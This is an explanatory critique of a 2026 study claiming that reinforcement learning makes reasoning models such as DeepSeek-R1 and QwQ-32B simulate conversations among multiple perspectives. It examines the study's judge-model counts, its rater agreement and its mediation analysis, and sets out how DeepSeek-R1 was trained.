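# Whether reinforcement learning produces society-of-thought reasoning: the evidence of the 2026 study

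## What the study claimed and what "spontaneous" could mean

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. This written reasoning, called the reasoning trace, can read like a conversation, with questions and answers, proposals, objections ("Wait, that can't be right") and new proposals. In January 2026, Kim, Lai and three colleagues proposed in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that such models reason better because they simulate an exchange between several perspectives, and that they develop this habit on their own when training rewards only right answers.

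*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* is a preprint by Junsol Kim, Shiyang Lai, Nino Scherrer, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Evans, of Google, the University of Chicago and the Santa Fe Institute. They submitted it on 15 January 2026. It is also listed at ICML 2026, the machine learning conference held in Seoul that July, probably as a workshop paper. The conference's entry has an abstract but no track. Google (2026) published a long list of its main-conference, position and journal-track papers there, which includes other work by Evans, Lai and Scherrer but not this study.

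### How rewarding answers can select a habit

Every language model discussed here started as a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Because a base model just continues text, it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on requests and good replies. To make a reasoning model, they add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and DeepSeek-V3, its instruction-tuned relative, share the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B and its instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct also share a base model.

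In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same puzzle many times. It writes one token at a time, choosing each at random according to the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token, so the attempts differ. A checker scores the answer in each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the tokens in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. The score doesn't show which sentences of the working led to the answer, so the simplest form of the method credits everything the model wrote in the attempt.

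Some made-up numbers show how this can select a habit that nobody asked for. Suppose a model questions its own working in 10 attempts out of 100, and that those attempts succeed 40% of the time while the others succeed 20% of the time. The hundred attempts then contain 22 right answers, 4 of them with self-questioning. Train the model to imitate only its right answers, and the share of self-questioning attempts goes from 10% to about 18% (4 out of 22). One more round takes it to about 31%. The rule is

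new odds of the habit = old odds × (success rate with the habit ÷ success rate without it),

and here the odds double every round.

A share that starts at zero stays at zero under this rule, because selection can only work on what the model already writes occasionally. In real networks, though, changing one habit changes others, and new combinations can appear. The share can also rise without the habit causing the success. If self-questioning attempts happened to be longer, and the extra length was what helped, self-questioning would still become more common.

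### The claims

Kim and colleagues define a society of thought as "text generation that simulates social exchange among multiple perspectives", and they add a purpose: to increase the diversity of ideas by giving the perspectives conversational roles that set them in competition. The first half describes how a text reads. The second half is about what the exchange does for the reasoning, and a trace could easily satisfy one without the other. The authors' case for both runs in this order:

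1. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write conversationally far more often than their instruction-tuned relatives. The comparison covers 8,262 benchmark problems and allows for the length of the trace. A separate language model, the judge model, counted questions with answers, shifts of perspective, conflicts and reconciliations.
2. Strengthening one internal feature linked to expressions of surprise, in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, doubled accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, from 27.1% to 54.8%.
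3. The perspectives that the judge model finds in reasoning models' traces differ more from one another in apparent personality and expertise.
4. A small base model, rewarded only for right answers and correct format, wrote more conversationally as its accuracy rose.
5. Small models that first trained on example dialogues then improved faster under reinforcement learning than models that first trained on monologues.

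The abstract concludes that better reasoning comes "not from extended computation alone" but from simulated interaction. The discussion section makes the milder claim that the social structure "might not be epiphenomenal", meaning that it may be part of how the model solves problems rather than a by-product. Only the training run on the small base model directly tests whether the habit arises by itself. Comparing finished models shows that the habit is there after training, but not which part of the training produced it.

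Kim and colleagues draw on a long history of expecting reasoning to look social. Marvin Minsky described intelligence as the product of many interacting agents, a "society of mind". Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in *The Enigma of Reason* that human reasoning evolved mainly as a social process, in which people argue across differing viewpoints. Mikhail Bakhtin and George Herbert Mead, among others, treated individual thought as an internalized conversation. Research on teams also finds that groups beat individuals on many reasoning tasks when members pool information, take balanced turns and dissent sincerely. Variety in extraversion and neuroticism seems to help a team, while variety in conscientiousness hurts it. The study found a similar pattern in its traces, with more variety in the first two traits and less in the last. This makes the hypothesis reasonable to test, but the analogy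 with teams is weak in one respect. Members of a human team know different things, whereas the voices in a single trace all draw on the same network and the same preceding text, so any benefit from their exchange can't come from pooling private information.

A society of thought in this sense also differs from a multi-agent debate, in which engineers run several models, or several copies of one, and prompt them to criticize each other's answers. The engineers design that conversation, so its origin is known. Kim and colleagues' claim concerns one model writing one continuous text, with no assigned speakers.

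The authors take no side on whether the voices in a trace are simulated people talking to each other or one computational mind simulating such a conversation. They doubt that the distinction is clear, since some theories hold that individual minds develop by simulating social interaction. They don't always stay neutral, however. In describing the small model's training, they write that two simulated personas are "recognizing their collectivity" when the model uses "we", though mathematics textbooks ordinarily use that pronoun too.

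A sharper version of the problem came up at a workshop in Montreal in March 2026, where Evans gave a talk under the study's title. *Social Reasoning and the Ecology of Thought* (Samiei, 2026) reports that another speaker, Cameron Jones of Stony Brook University, asked whether socially fluent models take part in social reasoning or only reproduce its outward patterns. Jones had evidence that some models pass for human in conversation as often as real people do, yet do worse than people on tests of reasoning about what others believe. Jones was talking about models in conversation with people, but the worry also applies to traces, because a text can have every mark of a debate even if the debate didn't decide anything.

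### Not rewarded, not instructed, not present before training

Kim and colleagues write that base models "spontaneously increase" conversational behaviours. "Spontaneously" could mean that the score did not reward these behaviours, or that the model was not prompted to produce them or shown worked examples of them. It could also mean that the base model did not produce them at all before reinforcement learning.

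"Spontaneous" could mean that a behavior was not rewarded, not instructed, or not present before training, and a behavior can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. If researchers tell a model to argue with itself but reward only its right answers, any arguing that follows is unrewarded but instructed. If a base model already writes "wait, let me check" in one attempt out of twenty, and training makes the phrase appear in every attempt without anyone rewarding or requesting it, the phrase is unrewarded and uninstructed but not new.

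Each sense of "spontaneous" also needs its own evidence. For the sense concerning reward, the formula is enough. The study's training run scored each attempt as 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format, where format meant putting the working and the answer inside the right tags. This gave no direct reward for conversation, but conversation could still receive substantial reward indirectly by appearing in attempts that scored well, which is the mechanism the study proposes.

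Whether a model was instructed to produce dialogue depends on its prompt and any earlier fine-tuning. Models first trained on example dialogues were deliberately taught to converse, so their later conversation is not evidence of spontaneity, though it may help show what dialogue does. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are harder to judge because other companies trained them and the study examined only the finished models.

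Testing whether conversational behavior was present before training requires counting it at step zero, in the same base model, with the same prompt and enough samples to catch rare events. A language model gives almost any sentence some tiny probability, so in practice "absent" has to mean too rare to turn up among the attempts that training learns from. Conversation is probably not that rare, because base models learn from human writing, which is full of interviews, forum threads and teachers who ask a question in order to answer it.

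The paper's wording varies on whether reinforcement learning produces new conversational behaviours or strengthens existing ones. The abstract uses the verb "increase", which fits a habit that the base model already had. The introduction says that a base model can "spontaneously develop" conversational behaviours, and the discussion says that social reasoning "emerges autonomously" through reinforcement learning. Both phrases suggest something new. But the paper's stated hypothesis is that reinforcement learning may "select and reward" patterns that resemble interaction, which requires some such patterns to be there already. A training run could therefore fully support the hypothesis without supporting the claim that the model developed a new behaviour.

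### How the claim travelled

The study's abstracts differ in what they claim. The ICML abstract keeps the sentence about base models but drops the word "spontaneously", and a rising count can support the claim that remains. It also drops the comparison with monologue training. Google's research site has a different abstract, credited to Kim, Evans and Lai (2026), which doesn't mention base models becoming more conversational under an accuracy reward. It attributes "over 60%" of the reasoning models' accuracy advantage to conversational behaviours and social roles, a figure missing from the preprint's abstract. It also reports that training on example dialogues helps even when the dialogues reach wrong answers.

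In a short summary for a wider audience, Evans wrote that reasoning models "spontaneously generate internal debates among simulated agents". The word "spontaneously" had described a small base model that the researchers trained themselves, but Evans applies it here to large commercial models whose training they did not observe. He also calls the voices "simulated agents", although the researchers decline in the paper to say what the voices are.

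The strongest wording came two months after the preprint, in a *Science* essay on the future of AI, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) wrote of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and similar models that "None of these models were trained to produce societies of thought." That may be true of what the developers intended, but the study's measurements don't show that it is true of what the models' training contained. They also wrote that the conversational structure "causally" accounts for the models' accuracy advantage, based on experiments that primed and amplified conversation. Those experiments used models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, the study has a statistical model of the relationship between conversation and accuracy, which is weaker evidence of cause. By the end of the essay, they describe the debate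 as going on "inside every reasoning model", though the study's comparison of released models covered only two.

Yet the same essay gives a good reason to doubt that conversation was absent before reinforcement learning. Evans and colleagues describe language models as "trained on the accumulated output of human social cognition". If so, a base model's training data includes a vast amount of people reasoning together, and reward may only have made the model do more of what it could already do.

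Press accounts mostly followed the authors' account. The Decoder's *Study finds AI reasoning models generate a "society of thought"* states in a subheading that reinforcement learning produces social reasoning "without explicit training". The text below it explains more exactly that nobody had to train the models on dialogue structures. The article also reports that the authors are neutral about the voices.

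In issue 444 of the AI newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark cited the findings as part of a case that language models are "becoming alive", in the sense that they must model other perspectives to solve hard problems. The paper makes no such claim. Clark also made a smaller error that matters more for the question of spontaneity, writing that the conversational patterns do not show up in "base pre-trained models like DeepSeek v3". Their absence from a base model would be direct evidence that the habit was not present before reinforcement learning. But the DeepSeek-V3 in the study is instruction-tuned, and that further training on requests and tidy replies may well have removed conversational habits that its base model had. None of the six released models in the comparison is a base model, so the comparison can't show what a base model does before reinforcement learning.

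## How a judge model counts conversation in a trace

Nearly every result in the study depends on the judge model's counts. The six released models together wrote almost 50,000 traces, too many for people to read, so Kim and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. It receives the text of a trace and a list of definitions, and returns whole-number counts, such as three questions with answers and one reconciliation.

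### What the judge counts

The judge fills in three score sheets, including one for the four conversational behaviours and one for four cognitive behaviours, or problem-solving habits. Kim and colleagues took the cognitive sheet from earlier work by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues.

| Sheet | Behaviour | What counts | Examples in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversational | Question and answer | A question that the trace later answers | "Why...? Because...", "Let's try X...? This gives us Y" |
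| Conversational | Perspective shift | A move to a different idea, viewpoint, assumption or approach | None |
| Conversational | Conflict of perspectives | Disagreement, correction or tension with another perspective | "Wait, that can't be right...", "No, actually..." |
| Conversational | Reconciliation | A synthesis that resolves conflicting views | "So perhaps both are true if..." |
| Cognitive | Verification | A check of the current result against the target | "Since 25 is not equal to 22" |
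| Cognitive | Backtracking | Giving up on a path and going back to try another | "Let me try again" |
| Cognitive | Subgoal setting | Breaking the problem into smaller goals | "First, I'll try to get close to half the target" |
| Cognitive | Backward chaining | Starting from the target and working back | "Let's work backwards from the target" |

The third sheet comes from sociology. In 1950 Robert Bales published a set of twelve roles that observers could use to classify what members of a small group say. The six task roles are asking for and giving suggestions (what to do), opinions (evaluation or analysis) and orientation (information). The three positive roles are showing solidarity, releasing tension (with a joke, for example) and agreeing. The three negative roles are disagreeing, showing tension and showing antagonism. The study mostly reports totals for four groups of roles: ask, give,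 positive and negative.

Many of these roles also fit ordinary technical prose that involves no group discussion. A statement of fact counts as giving orientation, "let us" as giving a suggestion, and an expression of uncertainty as showing tension. The average DeepSeek-R1 trace scored 29.7 for giving orientation, 3.8 for tension and 2.6 for disagreement. Solidarity and antagonism, which the prompt ties to raising or lowering someone else's status, both averaged 0.00. So the "negative" roles in these traces are doubt and correction, and almost nothing is directed at another person.

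### From counts to voices

The judge reads the trace with a different prompt to find perspectives. In that prompt, Kim and colleagues define a perspective as a "distinct cognitive perspective or reasoning role" and list signs of one. The signs include the words "however", "but", "alternatively", "wait", "let me check" and "actually", as well as changes of activity, such as going from setting up the problem to calculating, checking, correcting an error or summarizing. Moving to another subproblem also counts. They instruct the judge to treat every identifiable shift as a boundary between perspectives.

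The judge then rates each perspective's personality by answering a ten-item questionnaire from that perspective's point of view. The items ("tends to find fault with others", "gets nervous easily") measure the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Each trait has two items and a score from 1 to 5. The judge also writes a short description of each perspective's expertise. Finally, it divides the trace into turns and assigns each turn to a perspective.

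The study's figures for diversity come from these profiles. Personality diversity on one trait is the standard deviation of the scores across the N perspectives in a trace:

P = √[ (1/N) × Σ (vᵢ − v̄)² ],

where vᵢ is the score of perspective i and v̄ is the average. For expertise, a small model turns each description into a vector, in such a way that similar descriptions get similar vectors, and diversity grows with the vectors' distance from their center. A trace with a single perspective scores zero on both measures.

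The main worked example is a DeepSeek-R1 trace on an organic chemistry question about how many chemically distinct hydrogen atoms the product of four reaction steps has. The judge found five perspectives in it. One plans and carries out the steps, and another recalls similar reactions. A "visualizer" tries to construct and name the molecules, a "critical verifier" checks earlier assumptions, and a pragmatist considers the multiple-choice options and decides. The judge found one perspective in DeepSeek-V3's much shorter trace on the same question.

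The five perspectives scored 2, 1, 5, 2 and 1 for neuroticism, a standard deviation of 1.47. The visualizer scored the 5, and its passages are full of phrases like "or something" and "I need to name it properly". The critical verifier scored 1 for agreeableness, the lowest possible. These personalities seem to follow almost directly from the activities. Once the prompt has made error-checking into a separate voice, that voice will "find fault with others", which counts as low agreeableness on the questionnaire. A trace that contains planning, struggling and checking would then show diverse personalities whatever produced it.

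The judge also appears to rely on small words when assigning turns. Eight passages in the published excerpt begin with "But", and the judge assigned all eight to the critical verifier. One reads, in full, "But with two equivalents, likely two additions." The judge scored it as a conflict of perspectives, although the planner's passage just before it already suggested that two reactions probably occur.

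The judge makes plainer mistakes in the study's other long example, in which DeepSeek-R1 rewrites the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". It scored several candidate sentences as antagonism, evidently because they mention hatred. The judge marks the start of each turn by copying the first ten words, and two passages in this trace start with the same ten words, which is apparently why a long stretch it had already split among several perspectives appears again as a single turn. Neither mistake affects the main results much, since antagonism hardly ever occurs and the behaviour counts don't depend on the turns.

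### How far the raters agree

Kim and colleagues compared Gemini's counts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and a human rater. They report intraclass correlations, which equal 1 when two raters' counts rise and fall together perfectly from trace to trace and are near 0 when the counts are unrelated.

| What the raters counted | Gemini and GPT-5.2 | Gemini and human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question and answer | 0.856 | 0.634 |
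| Perspective shift | 0.849 | 0.737 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 0.912 | 0.864 |
| Reconciliation | 0.804 | 0.664 |
| Bales: ask | 0.939 | 0.836 |
| Bales: give | 0.864 | 0.666 |
| Bales: positive | 0.939 | 0.870 |
| Bales: negative | 0.838 | 0.779 |
| Verification | 0.995 | 0.981 |
| Backtracking | 0.829 | 0.921 |
| Subgoal setting | 0.810 | 0.559 |
| Backward chaining | 0.756 | 0.578 |

Agreement is respectable overall, and the judge agrees well with the human on conflict, the behaviour that matters most for the idea of a debate. Of the four conversational behaviours, question and answer has the lowest agreement. One reason may be that the judge doesn't require an explicit question. It counted a question and answer in the opening passage of the chemistry trace, which has no question mark. In all eight social categories, Gemini agreed more closely with GPT-5.2 than with the person. The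 person may have been less careful with long traces, or language models may interpret these categories in a similar way that differs from how people do.

The table is based on only 80 traces, 30 on general problems and 50 from the study's own reinforcement learning run. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.634 has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.48 to 0.75. If the authors pooled the two sets, as the lack of separate figures suggests, agreement probably also looks better than it would within either set, because any two raters will find more of most things in long science traces than in short attempts at a puzzle.

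This type of correlation also ignores constant differences. If the judge always counted three more conflicts than the human, the correlation would still be perfect. This matters because what counts as one "conflict" is not fixed. Kim and colleagues print separate scores for each passage of the chemistry example, and these add up to 36 conflicts in an excerpt that stops before the problem is solved. For the main results, the prompt has the judge score each whole trace at once, and DeepSeek-R1 averages about six conflicts per trace on graduate-level science questions. The chemistry trace may contain unusually many conflicts, but I would guess that most of the gap comes from how much text the judge reads at a time.

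 Comparisons between traces can survive this as long as the judge always reads whole traces, but the absolute counts can't bear much weight.

### The test on real debates

Kim and colleagues used a different check for how well the judge identifies perspectives, testing it on text with a known number of speakers. They took 1,196 conversations among two to eight people from Intelligence Squared, a public debate series, removed the speaker labels and merged each conversation into one block of text. The judge's estimates had a rank correlation with the true numbers of 0.86 for speakers and 0.89 for turns. It assigned 82% of the tokens to the right person when there were two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. The average is 73% when these figures are weighted by how often the judge finds each number of perspectives in model traces.

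The judge's descriptions of expertise did less well when tested but were still useful. Their diversity correlated at 0.55 with the diversity of the speakers' real biographies. The study reports no such test for the personality scores.

The judge's ability to tell people apart in an unlabelled transcript doesn't show that a text by one author contains distinct speakers. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (2016), which introduced the dataset, describes live events where two sides set out their arguments in opening statements before any discussion begins. The speakers therefore bring distinct positions, and they probably also address each other by name, which would still be visible without the labels. A trace offers no such clues. The prompt for dividing traces into turns also includes instructions to mark moderator interjections and time warnings, which make sense only in a debate.

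The more serious gap is that every conversation in the test had at least two speakers. The test therefore could not show whether the judge finds several voices in a text that has only one, which is the error to worry about with traces. Running the same prompts on texts by one person that are full of second thoughts, such as a mathematician's rough notes or a transcript of someone thinking aloud, would show how often the judge makes this error.

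The judge doesn't always find multiple voices. It found only one in each of DeepSeek-V3's two example traces. But those traces contain little self-correction, so the judge would count one voice in each whether it was detecting voices or just changes of direction. In the sentence-rewriting trace, it also counted two perspective shifts, a conflict of perspectives and a reconciliation despite finding only one perspective, so its scoring doesn't require two perspectives for a conflict.

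### One passage, several scores

The conversational and cognitive sheets also overlap. "Wait, that can't be right" is an example of conflict and "Let me try again" is an example of backtracking, but a model that has found a mistake could easily write one right after the other. Backtracking means dropping one approach for another, which is also a perspective shift.

One line in the chemistry trace proposes a chemical name and rejects it: "Actually, it's 7-(tert-butoxy)-1,4-dihydro-1,4-epoxynaphthalene derivative? No." The judge gave this single line seven marks across all three sheets, for a question with an answer, a conflict of perspectives, a request for orientation, a disagreement, a show of tension, a verification and a backtrack.

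The rest of the excerpt has the same tendency. The judge marked backtracking in ten of its 57 passages. Nine of those ten also contain a conflict of perspectives, compared with 19 of the other 47. When the study reports that conversational behaviours accompany or facilitate cognitive ones, some of that relationship comes from counting the same sentences twice. Scoring separate stretches of text would help avoid this, for example by testing whether a question in one passage makes a check in a later passage more likely.

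Researchers can also label such traces reliably without identifying voices in them. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) treats a trace as a network of steps. It labels each step by type, such as planning, reasoning or reflection, and also labels the links between steps by type. A "verify" link leads from a step to a plan for checking it, and an "attack" link leads from a step to a later one that contradicts or corrects it. The rejected chemical name would easily fit this scheme as a proposal followed by its correction.

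Two people independently labelled each of 31 traces from an early version of QwQ-32B, about 2,100 steps in all. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.89 for the steps and 0.92 for the links. These figures aren't directly comparable with the study's correlations, and the annotators' task was easier because a colleague had already divided the text into steps. Lee and colleagues then used language models to apply the scheme to traces from five models, including DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and their instruction-tuned relatives. People can thus agree closely when they describe these traces as a single text being revised, so agreement among raters isn't enough to favour describing them as several voices.

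### What speaks for the measure

There is still good reason to take the counts seriously. Two models and a person found broadly similar amounts of questioning and conflict in the same traces, so the counts track something real in the text, even if "conversation" is the wrong name for it. The overlap between the two sheets is not evidence for or against simulated personas. Kim and colleagues suggest that verification and backtracking may take place through a conversation among such personas, in which case one sentence should score on both sheets. But it would also score on both if there were no personas.

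The study's best independent check uses a language model's activations as it processes the traces, instead of the judge's reading of them. Kim and colleagues fed traces from DeepSeek-R1 and three instruction-tuned models into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then applied a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. A language model used written descriptions of the features to sort them into personality, expertise and other features. DeepSeek-R1's traces activated a wider range of both personality and expertise features than the other models' traces, and spread the activity more evenly among them.

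This result is a useful addition because it doesn't depend on a prompt that lists "wait" and "but" as signs of a new voice. But the activations come from Llama processing text that DeepSeek-R1 wrote, so they are evidence about the text, not about what happened inside DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's traces are also long, and longer texts have more chances to activate any given feature. The paper describes a correction for length in its steering experiment but not in this comparison.

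The feature labels are also doubtful. In the steering experiment, which used the same sorting procedure on a related model, feature 26139 appears in the lists of both personality and expertise features, with identical activation rates. The personality list describes it as "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement", while the expertise list describes it as "mathematical concepts related to integers and their properties". The second description is probably better, since the texts in that experiment were solutions to arithmetic puzzles.

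## Comparing released models with and without reasoning training

Kim and colleagues used the judge's counts to compare six released models on 8,262 problems from six public benchmarks. More than half (4,436) come from BigBench Hard, a collection of short puzzles about logic, language and counting. The rest are graduate-level science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro), stories such as murder mysteries that take several inferences to solve (MuSR), and tests of following instructions exactly (IFEval). Each model answered every problem once, producing 49,572 traces in total. Instruction-tuned models don't normally write a separate trace, so the researchers prompted them to reason step by step inside tags before answering.

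The study mainly compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. The models in each pair share a base model. The study also includes two instruction-tuned Llamas, with 70 and 8 billion parameters. They help to rule out size as the explanation, because conversational behaviours were uncommon in all four instruction-tuned models, from the smallest to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.

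For each behaviour, a regression estimates how much more likely a reasoning model is than its partner to show it at least twice in a trace. The regression compares traces on the same problem, so differences in problem difficulty can't explain the result. It also adjusts for trace length, using the logarithm of the word count. A figure of +0.345 means that, on the same problem and at the same length, about 34 or 35 more traces in every hundred contain the behaviour at least twice for the reasoning model than for its partner. The table gives these adjusted differences beside the raw average counts per trace.

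| Behaviour | R1 vs. V3, adjusted | R1 and V3, raw counts | QwQ vs. Qwen, adjusted | QwQ and Qwen, raw counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question and answer | +0.345 | 6.74 and 3.07 | +0.459 | 6.68 and 2.35 |
| Perspective shift | +0.213 | 3.47 and 1.09 | +0.378 | 5.41 and 0.79 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +0.012 | 3.19 and 1.50 | +0.293 | 5.27 and 0.97 |
| Reconciliation | +0.191 | 1.97 and 0.61 | +0.344 | 2.52 and 0.41 |

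Seven of the eight adjusted differences are large and statistically very clear. The exception is conflict in the DeepSeek pair, where the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.003 to 0.027, which includes zero. Kim and colleagues give the other seven figures in their main text but this one only in a supplementary table. It deserves more prominence, because DeepSeek-R1 is their leading example and conflict is the behaviour closest to a debate. DeepSeek-R1's traces contain about twice as many conflicts as DeepSeek-V3's, but this seems to be because they are longer.

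The results on Bales's roles support the study's claim a little better. DeepSeek-R1 was more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to take negative roles (+0.162), which in these traces mostly means expressing doubt or disagreement, and QwQ-32B's lead over its non-reasoning counterpart was much larger (+0.450). Both reasoning models also scored higher on positive roles (+0.278 and +0.312) and on asking (+0.189 and +0.200). The models hardly differed in giving information, since nearly every trace does it.

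DeepSeek-V3 averages three questions with answers per trace, but only about one request for information per hundred traces, and even fewer requests for opinions or suggestions. So the judge must often be counting a question where the text doesn't ask one, as it did in the chemistry trace. DeepSeek-R1 averages more than three such requests per trace. The clearest difference between the two models may therefore be that DeepSeek-R1 writes actual questions, which DeepSeek-V3 almost never does.

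The adjustment for length assumes that the chance of a behaviour rises with length in the same way for all six models. If few of DeepSeek-V3's traces are as long as a typical DeepSeek-R1 trace, the regression has to extrapolate. And if reasoning training lengthens traces partly by making the model question itself, holding length constant removes some of the effect under study. The adjusted figures are therefore better for judging whether reasoning models write more conversationally at a given length than for estimating how much more conversation their training produced overall.

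### Harder problems

DeepSeek-R1 also writes more conversationally on harder problems. Kim and colleagues measured difficulty by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each problem from 1 to 7 and by counting how many of the four instruction-tuned models got it wrong. The two measures agree moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.53, and by both, nearly all the behaviours and roles were more common on harder problems. Traces contain an average of about six conflicts on GPQA's main set (mean Gemini rating 5.5) and half a conflict on puzzles about true and false expressions (rated 1.2).

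The pattern has exceptions. Gemini gave one set of logical deduction puzzles the lowest difficulty rating, 1.08, but traces on them average 3.1 conflicts, while traces on logical fallacy problems, rated 4.15, average 2.1. The raw counts are also hard to reconcile. The study lists averages for its ten hardest and ten easiest tasks, and weighting these by the number of problems gives about 4.2 questions with answers per trace. The overall average is 6.74, so the remaining tasks, all of middling difficulty, would need to average more than nine, but none of the twenty listed tasks reaches nine.

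Because this comparison stays within one model, it shows that the habit varies with the problem, but not that the variation is social. The difficulty figures are averages without the adjustment for length, and hard problems probably produce longer traces. Hard problems also give any solver more wrong turns to correct, so a single careful reasoner would say "wait" more often on them too.

### Numbers of voices and their personalities

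Going by the study's chart, the judge found about three perspectives in the average trace from a reasoning model and about one and a half in that from an instruction-tuned model. The perspectives in reasoning models' traces also differed more in expertise, by 0.179 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.250 for QwQ-32B on the study's distance measure. The next table shows how much larger or smaller the spread in each personality trait was in the reasoning models than in their instruction-tuned partners, in points on a 1-to-5 scale, after adjusting for the number of perspectives.

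| Trait | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuroticism | +0.567 | +0.825 |
| Agreeableness | +0.297 | +0.490 |
| Openness | +0.110 | +0.268 |
| Extraversion | +0.103 | +0.253 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.291 | −0.402 |

Kim and colleagues interpret the large figures for neuroticism and agreeableness as a sign that the voices challenge one another more. They interpret the lower spread in conscientiousness as a sign that all the voices work hard, and describe most of DeepSeek-R1's personas as "surprisingly disciplined and hard-working".

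There is a simpler explanation for much of this. Doubts and corrections are enough to widen the spread in neuroticism and agreeableness, as in the chemistry trace. The questionnaire's items for conscientiousness ask whether someone does a thorough job or tends to be lazy. Planning, calculating and checking all look thorough, and training that rewards right answers does little to encourage lazy writing.

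The results also depend heavily on the adjustment for the number of perspectives. Many traces from instruction-tuned models contain a single perspective, so their spread is zero, the lowest possible value. The negative figures for conscientiousness therefore depend on the spread the regression predicts for traces with several perspectives, and relatively few of the instruction-tuned models' traces have several.

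### How much of the accuracy advantage goes through conversation

Kim and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the reasoning models' higher accuracy comes from their conversational habits. They used a mediation analysis, which divides a difference in outcome among the factors that may explain it. Suppose that reasoning models ask two more questions per trace, and that each extra question is associated with one more percentage point of accuracy among traces that are otherwise alike. Questions would then account for 2 × 1 = 2 points of the difference in accuracy. They used one system of equations to estimate these products for eight social behaviours (the four conversational behaviours and the four groups of Bales roles) and the four cognitive behaviours.

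The total effect of being a reasoning model was 0.26, or 26 percentage points of accuracy. The effect through social behaviours accounted for 0.07 of this, and another 0.01 came through social behaviours that were accompanied by more cognitive behaviours, such as checking. The effect through cognitive behaviours alone was indistinguishable from zero. The direct effect, which the counted behaviours didn't explain, was 0.06.

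These parts add up to 0.14, which is 0.12 less than the total, even though the authors define the total as the sum of the parts. The gap is far too large to be a rounding error, and they don't explain it. It could reflect trace length, which the accuracy equation includes as a control but the list of routes leaves out. If so, length would account for more of the advantage than conversation does, which would fit poorly with the abstract's emphasis on interaction over "extended computation alone".

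The gap also makes it hard to say what share of the advantage conversation explains. The two social routes together account for 0.08, which is 31% of 0.26 but 57% of 0.14, the sum of the listed parts. Kim and colleagues write in the preprint that social behaviours explain "more than 20%", while the abstract on Google's research site says "over 60%". The higher figure is close to the 57%.

Some features of the equations push the estimate up and others probably push it down. As printed, the equations adjust accuracy, but not the social behaviours, for length. DeepSeek-R1's extra conflicts can therefore count towards the social route even though they disappear when length is held constant. The equations also compare traces across different problems. Conversation is more common on hard problems, where models fail more often, which would tend to make it look less useful than it is. The comparison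 group also includes the small 8-billion-parameter Llama, so part of the 0.26 may have nothing to do with reasoning training.

The zero for cognitive behaviours may be unreliable. The conversational and cognitive counts overlap, and when two counts rise and fall together, a regression provides little basis for separating their effects. Slightly different definitions could shift much of the 0.07 from one route to the other.

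Even if done perfectly, this analysis couldn't establish cause, because nobody manipulated the conversational behaviour. Reasoning training might make a model better at algebra and, separately, make it write more questions, so the questions would accompany right answers without contributing to them. Mediation analysis gives causal estimates only if no unmeasured factor affects both the behaviour and the outcome, and training that changes an entire network is very likely to be such a factor.

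### What else separates the paired models

Attributing the differences to reward would require pairs of models that differ only in reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek's account of the training shows that DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 differ in much more than that.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models. DeepSeek made the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base without first fine-tuning it on examples. The reward was based only on correct answers and correct format, weighted equally. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer, and DeepSeek deliberately gave no instructions about what the reasoning should contain. Accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, an American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

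R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1, the model that it promoted to users, in four stages:

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long worked examples that showed "a conversational, human-aligned thinking process".
2. **First reinforcement learning.** The model earned rewards for right answers and also for keeping its reasoning in one language.
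3. **Second fine-tuning.** DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning traces with correct answers, sampled from the model produced by the previous stage, and the rest covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks.
4. **Second reinforcement learning.** Rewards for right answers continued, and DeepSeek added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness model scored the reasoning as well as the final answer.

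The supplement to the paper's *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), explains where the conversational style came from. DeepSeek sampled traces from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and readable formatting. Human annotators then rewrote traces in a "more natural, human conversational style". A language model rewrote more traces using theirs as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek preferred examples that included reflection and verification, and wanted them in the first person because users find that more engaging. DeepSeek also asked for a conversational tone in its guidelines for the thinking process in the second fine-tuning.

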